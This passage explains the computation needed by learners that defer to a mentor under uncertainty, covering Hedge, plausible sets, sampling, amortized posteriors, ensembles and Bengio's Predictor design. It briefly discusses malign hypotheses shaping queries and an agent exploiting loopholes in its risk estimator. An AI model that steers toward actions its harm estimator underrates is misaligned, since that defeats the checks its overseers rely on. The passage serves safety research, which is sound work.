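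A pair of sums like this is a neural network with three units. Modern language models have billions of weights.

### A list of 10<sup>18</sup> policies

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because posteriors are hard to compute in complex environments. Their distance check takes little computation, since the learner only compares the new input with recorded ones. But their method also runs Hedge, which keeps a weight for every policy on the designer's list.

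For a class of VC dimension $d$ and the smoothed inputs they assume, a list of at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies is enough. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of uniformly random inputs on which the closest listed policy may differ from the mentor's. Their formulas set $\varepsilon$ according to the length of the run. With one input number, it is 0.01 for 1,000 steps and 0.0001 for a million:

| VC dimension $d$ | Policies for 1,000 steps | Policies for a million steps |
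|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | 410,000 |
| 2 | 17 million | 170 billion |
| 5 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ |

At a billion policies per second, a computer would need 37 years to go through the list of $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ policies once. Plaut and colleagues estimate that the running time is at least the size of the list multiplied by the number of steps, plus the time to build the list. They leave open whether anyone can reduce the running time.

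The bounds are sometimes loose. For thresholds between 0 and 1, 50 evenly spaced policies would be enough, instead of 4,100. But a learner without a prior can need as much computation as one with a prior.

The length of the list has much less effect on safety, because Hedge's error bound depends on the logarithm of that length, which is 42 for the list of $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ and 65 for the list of $1.2 \times 10^{28}$. The bound can therefore be low even when the list is too long for anyone to run the method.

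### Posteriors and their most alarming hypotheses

A Bayesian learner with the same list would do similar work, multiplying each weight by a likelihood and dividing by the total. Some posteriors are easier to compute. For example, a learner with a uniform prior over the rate at which a doctor approves a type of request needs only the numbers of approvals and refusals.

The learner can also use a shortcut in Cohen and colleagues' travel agency example. If the mentor chooses each feature independently, the posterior over 531,441 hypotheses splits into 12 parts with three values each, so the learner can store just 36 numbers.

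The plausible set doesn't split this way, because whether a hypothesis belongs to it depends on the product of 12 probabilities and on how that product ranks among all the others. A computer can easily search half a million combinations, but with 40 unknown probabilities instead of 12 there would be about $10^{19}$, while the posterior would still fit in 120 numbers.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Their bound on harm also uses the highest estimate of harm in the set for each proposed action, so the learner must search the set again at every decision. A complete theory of real-world data would generally be too large for such a search. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

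### When a sample misses the truth

Monte Carlo methods replace the full list with a random sample of hypotheses, drawn in proportion to their posterior probabilities. This works well for averages. With 10,000 independent samples, a learner can usually estimate the average probability of harm to within one percentage point, however many hypotheses there are.

Sampling works badly for worst cases. If the sample omits the true hypothesis, its highest risk estimate may be lower than the true risk, and the proof of the harm bound fails.

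Suppose $N$ hypotheses start with equal priors, and the designer wants a 95% guarantee. The truth's posterior may then fall as low as $1/(20N)$. At that posterior, the learner needs about $60N$ samples to have a 95% chance of drawing the truth at least once, so going through the whole list would take less computation. In most runs the truth's posterior stays well above this floor and a smaller sample is enough, but the guarantee is also supposed to cover the runs where it falls close to the floor.

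The learner can improve its chances by looking for trouble. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes sampling hypotheses as if harm had already followed from the action. This multiplies each hypothesis's chance of selection by the harm it predicts. In the earlier example with three remaining hypotheses, the effect is large:

| Posterior | Chance of harm | Share of samples, given harm |
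|---|---|---|
| 98.99% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 2% |

The learner now needs about 150 samples, instead of 30,000, to have a 95% chance of finding the third hypothesis. Bengio would train a neural network to draw these samples. His collaborator David Dalrymple proposes having a network construct a proof that no hypothesis exceeds the limit. A valid proof would preserve the guarantee even if the network that found it was unreliable.

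### Networks that output a posterior

In amortized inference, a developer trains a network on many examples so that it can later output an approximate posterior in one pass. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) presents a single network that handles different priors, likelihoods and numbers of unknowns. On synthetic and real data, its approximations were competitive with those of NUTS, a standard sampling method, and took much less computation per problem.

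Ko and Domke's network outputs a Gaussian distribution, which has only one peak. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 99% chance that a doctor's limit is 8 units and a 1% chance that it is 3. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread assigns a probability of about $10^{-23}$ to limits of 3 or less. A learner that would have asked its mentor because of the 1% chance now has no reason to ask. Ko and Domke can improve accuracy by drawing samples from the Gaussian and reweighting them, but in this example the samples would almost never land near 3.

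Bengio calls this kind of error a missing mode and considers it the most dangerous. If the network instead gives too much weight to a false hypothesis, the learner becomes too cautious and makes some unnecessary queries. Developers can also catch such a hypothesis by sampling it and comparing it with the data, but they can't catch a missing hypothesis this way because the network almost never produces it.

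Bengio proposes to fix this by drawing hypotheses from a second, more exploratory source during training and including the theories that people have already published. The network could then miss only theories that people have also missed. This would help with a known drug interaction, but much less with one doctor's private habits.

The networks' accuracy also depends on their training data. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) notes that developers usually train these networks on data simulated from the candidate models. The networks may therefore be unreliable when a model fits the real data poorly, but a proper comparison needs accurate results for those models too. A learner with a mentor has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs, where it most needs a reliable posterior.

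The network's posterior can be partially checked by computing the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, for different hypotheses. This ratio is the same for every hypothesis if the posterior is exact, so if it varies, the network is wrong. But the check can detect a missing hypothesis only if someone computes the ratio for that hypothesis.

A planner can make these errors more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in its risk estimator. If the network badly underestimates the harm of one action in 10,000, an agent that considers 100,000 actions will have about ten such actions to choose from.

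### Running a hundred networks

Developers can also train several networks and have the learner act only if they all agree. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, discusses an ensemble of about 100, each trained from a different random starting point. As under the unanimity rule, malign networks can then only make the learner ask its mentor, provided at least one network is benign and always at least as accurate as the others.

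Demski first objects that this takes 100 times as much computation as using one network. The number of networks needed depends on how often training produces a safe one. Demski suggests about 10 if the chance is 10%, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01%. These figures are rather low, because ten independent runs with a 10% chance each would include a safe network only 65% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take 29 runs.

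The runs are also unlikely to be independent. Demski expects uncertainty about whether a training method is safe to be almost entirely shared between runs. If there is a 50% chance that a method never produces a safe network, no number of runs can raise the chance of having one above 50%. Networks trained on the same data may all have learned to ignore allergies, and would then agree to give the drug. The unanimity proof does not apply in that case because it assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses.

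Demski further objects to assuming realizability, because the good hypothesis has to be so accurate that no malign one ever outperforms it by luck, and no realistic hypothesis about a person is that accurate. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each, there would be $10^{100}$ possible brains, and the learner might have to consider that many to include an exact copy of its mentor.

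Cohen replied that the method is no slower than an ideal Bayesian search for the single best hypothesis. Such a search has to examine many hypotheses anyway, and the learner only has to keep the runners-up. Demski accepted this for the ideal method, but pointed out that deep learning doesn't compare many hypotheses. It adjusts one network step by step, so 100 networks take 100 times as much computation to train and run as one. Keeping earlier versions from a single training run wouldn't help much, because they are similar to the final one and mostly worse.

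Cohen proposed extracting diverse hypotheses from one network, rather than training $10^{100}$ networks, because a generally intelligent network must be able to come up with such hypotheses. Demski asked how anyone would check whether the hypotheses agree. Cohen considered this a hard but clear research problem, and argued that a method that works in theory is a good place to start looking for a practical one.

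They also disagreed about what happens when no hypothesis is exactly right. Demski imagined a mentor, Sally, with unrelated opinions about flowers and butter. A benign hypothesis happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one about butter. If butter then becomes important to Sally, the benign hypothesis may drop out of the top 100. Cohen answered that some benign hypothesis should also be right about butter, but conceded that a method that generates only a few hypotheses might miss it. That risk is serious when the learner uses 100 networks instead of an exhaustive search.

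Demski thought the most serious problem was malign hypotheses rather than computation. These hypotheses can still influence when the learner asks, and might cause it to ask when asking does harm. Cohen thought this gave them little power, because the mentor's answer refutes any hypothesis that forced the query with a wrong prediction. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys only about 20 bits.

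### Evidence from language models

Recent tests suggest that approximate posteriors can improve a language model's confidence estimates without the computation an ensemble requires. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) tested a method that needs no extra parameters or repeated fine-tuning. On a Qwen model with 2.7 billion active parameters, the method had a lower calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) than Bayesian-LoRA, another approximation, on five of six tasks. It matched or beat ensembles on log loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors.

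The same paper tested fine-tuned models on five sets of questions unlike those used for fine-tuning. The method had the highest accuracy on all five, including 66.5% on WG-S (commonsense questions), 63.7% on ARC-C (science questions) and 61.2% on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). It also had the lowest log loss of any method tested, at 0.5 on WG-S and 0.7 on ARC-C.

These are useful improvements, but a learner that answered every MMLU question without asking would still be wrong 39% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can identify the questions it will get wrong. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help the learner decide when to ask.

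Amortized estimators have had mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced a sampling procedure that ran separately for each patient with a network that outputs a posterior in one pass. The network closely preserved the decision and the posterior mean, but it collapsed on one of three benchmarks. The paper treats this as a limitation of amortized inference in cases with little ambiguity. Even an accurate mean may not be enough for a learner with a mentor, because a cautious rule depends on improbable hypotheses that hardly affect the mean.

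### Progress on Bengio's programme

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues turns the earlier proposal into a more detailed design. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. For harder questions, a second model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might matter, such as "the patient has an allergy". The Predictor estimates their probabilities too, and the system averages over several sets of these statements. Sampling more sets won't correct for a relevant statement, such as the one about the allergy, that the Explainer never proposes.

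They assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's estimates converge to the exact posterior on almost all the questions it will face. Serious overconfidence then becomes rare. For example, the share of questions on which the Predictor estimates the risk at below 1% but the exact posterior risk is above 2% tends to zero. But some of these questions can remain after any finite amount of training. If they make up one in 100,000, a learner that faces a million questions will meet about ten of them.

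A safety margin can compensate for small errors. If the limit on risk is 1% and the Predictor is never off by more than 0.3 percentage points, the learner can act when the estimate is below 0.7%. But with 100 equally probable hypotheses, a 95% guarantee required a threshold of 0.05%. An error of 0.3 points is six times that threshold, so the learner would have to ask every time.

Efficient approximation of the posterior and empirical tests are still future work. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch, which takes more compute than starting from an existing language model. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

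### Calibrating an approximate posterior

A designer who doesn't trust the probabilities in an approximate posterior can still use them to score actions for conformal prediction. If the cases are exchangeable, the prediction set includes the mentor's action at the guaranteed rate, as it would with scores from any other model.

This restores coverage, but it doesn't make the probabilities correct, because the conformal rule uses only the order of the scores. With the earlier threshold of 0.6, an action passed if its probability was at least 40%. If the designer squares every score, the threshold becomes 0.36 and the same actions pass, but the lowest passing probability is now 64%. Coverage is the same in both versions, so it can't show which set of probabilities is right, or whether either set is.

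The difference matters for individual patients. Suppose a network estimates a 1% chance of error for every patient. That estimate is right for 90% of them, but the other 10% are unlike the patients in its training data, and their real chance of error is 50%. The overall error rate is 5.9%, so a learner that never asks meets a 10% target. With a good posterior, the learner would have identified the unfamiliar patients and sent them to the doctor.

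Calibration doesn't restore the lower bound on the truth's posterior either, because the proof of that bound requires exact updates. If each approximate update makes the truth's posterior 1% smaller than it should be, then after 1,000 updates it is about 0.004% of its correct value, and the truth may have dropped out of the plausible set long before then.

The confidence set that compares each hypothesis's posterior with its own prior is easier to protect. That ratio equals the probability the hypothesis gave to the data, divided by the probability the Bayesian mixture gave to it. The learner can replace the mixture with any predictor $q$, including a neural network, as long as $q$ gives probabilities that add up to 1 before each answer arrives. If $h^*$ is true, the expected change in the inverse ratio at each step is a factor of

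$$\sum_z h^*(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{h^*(z)} \le \sum_z q(z) = 1.$$

The inverse ratio is therefore still a supermartingale, so the guarantee still holds, and a bad predictor, like a bad prior, only leads to more queries. The learner must still check whether any hypothesis in the set recommends a different action, and replacing the mixture doesn't reduce the computation this takes.
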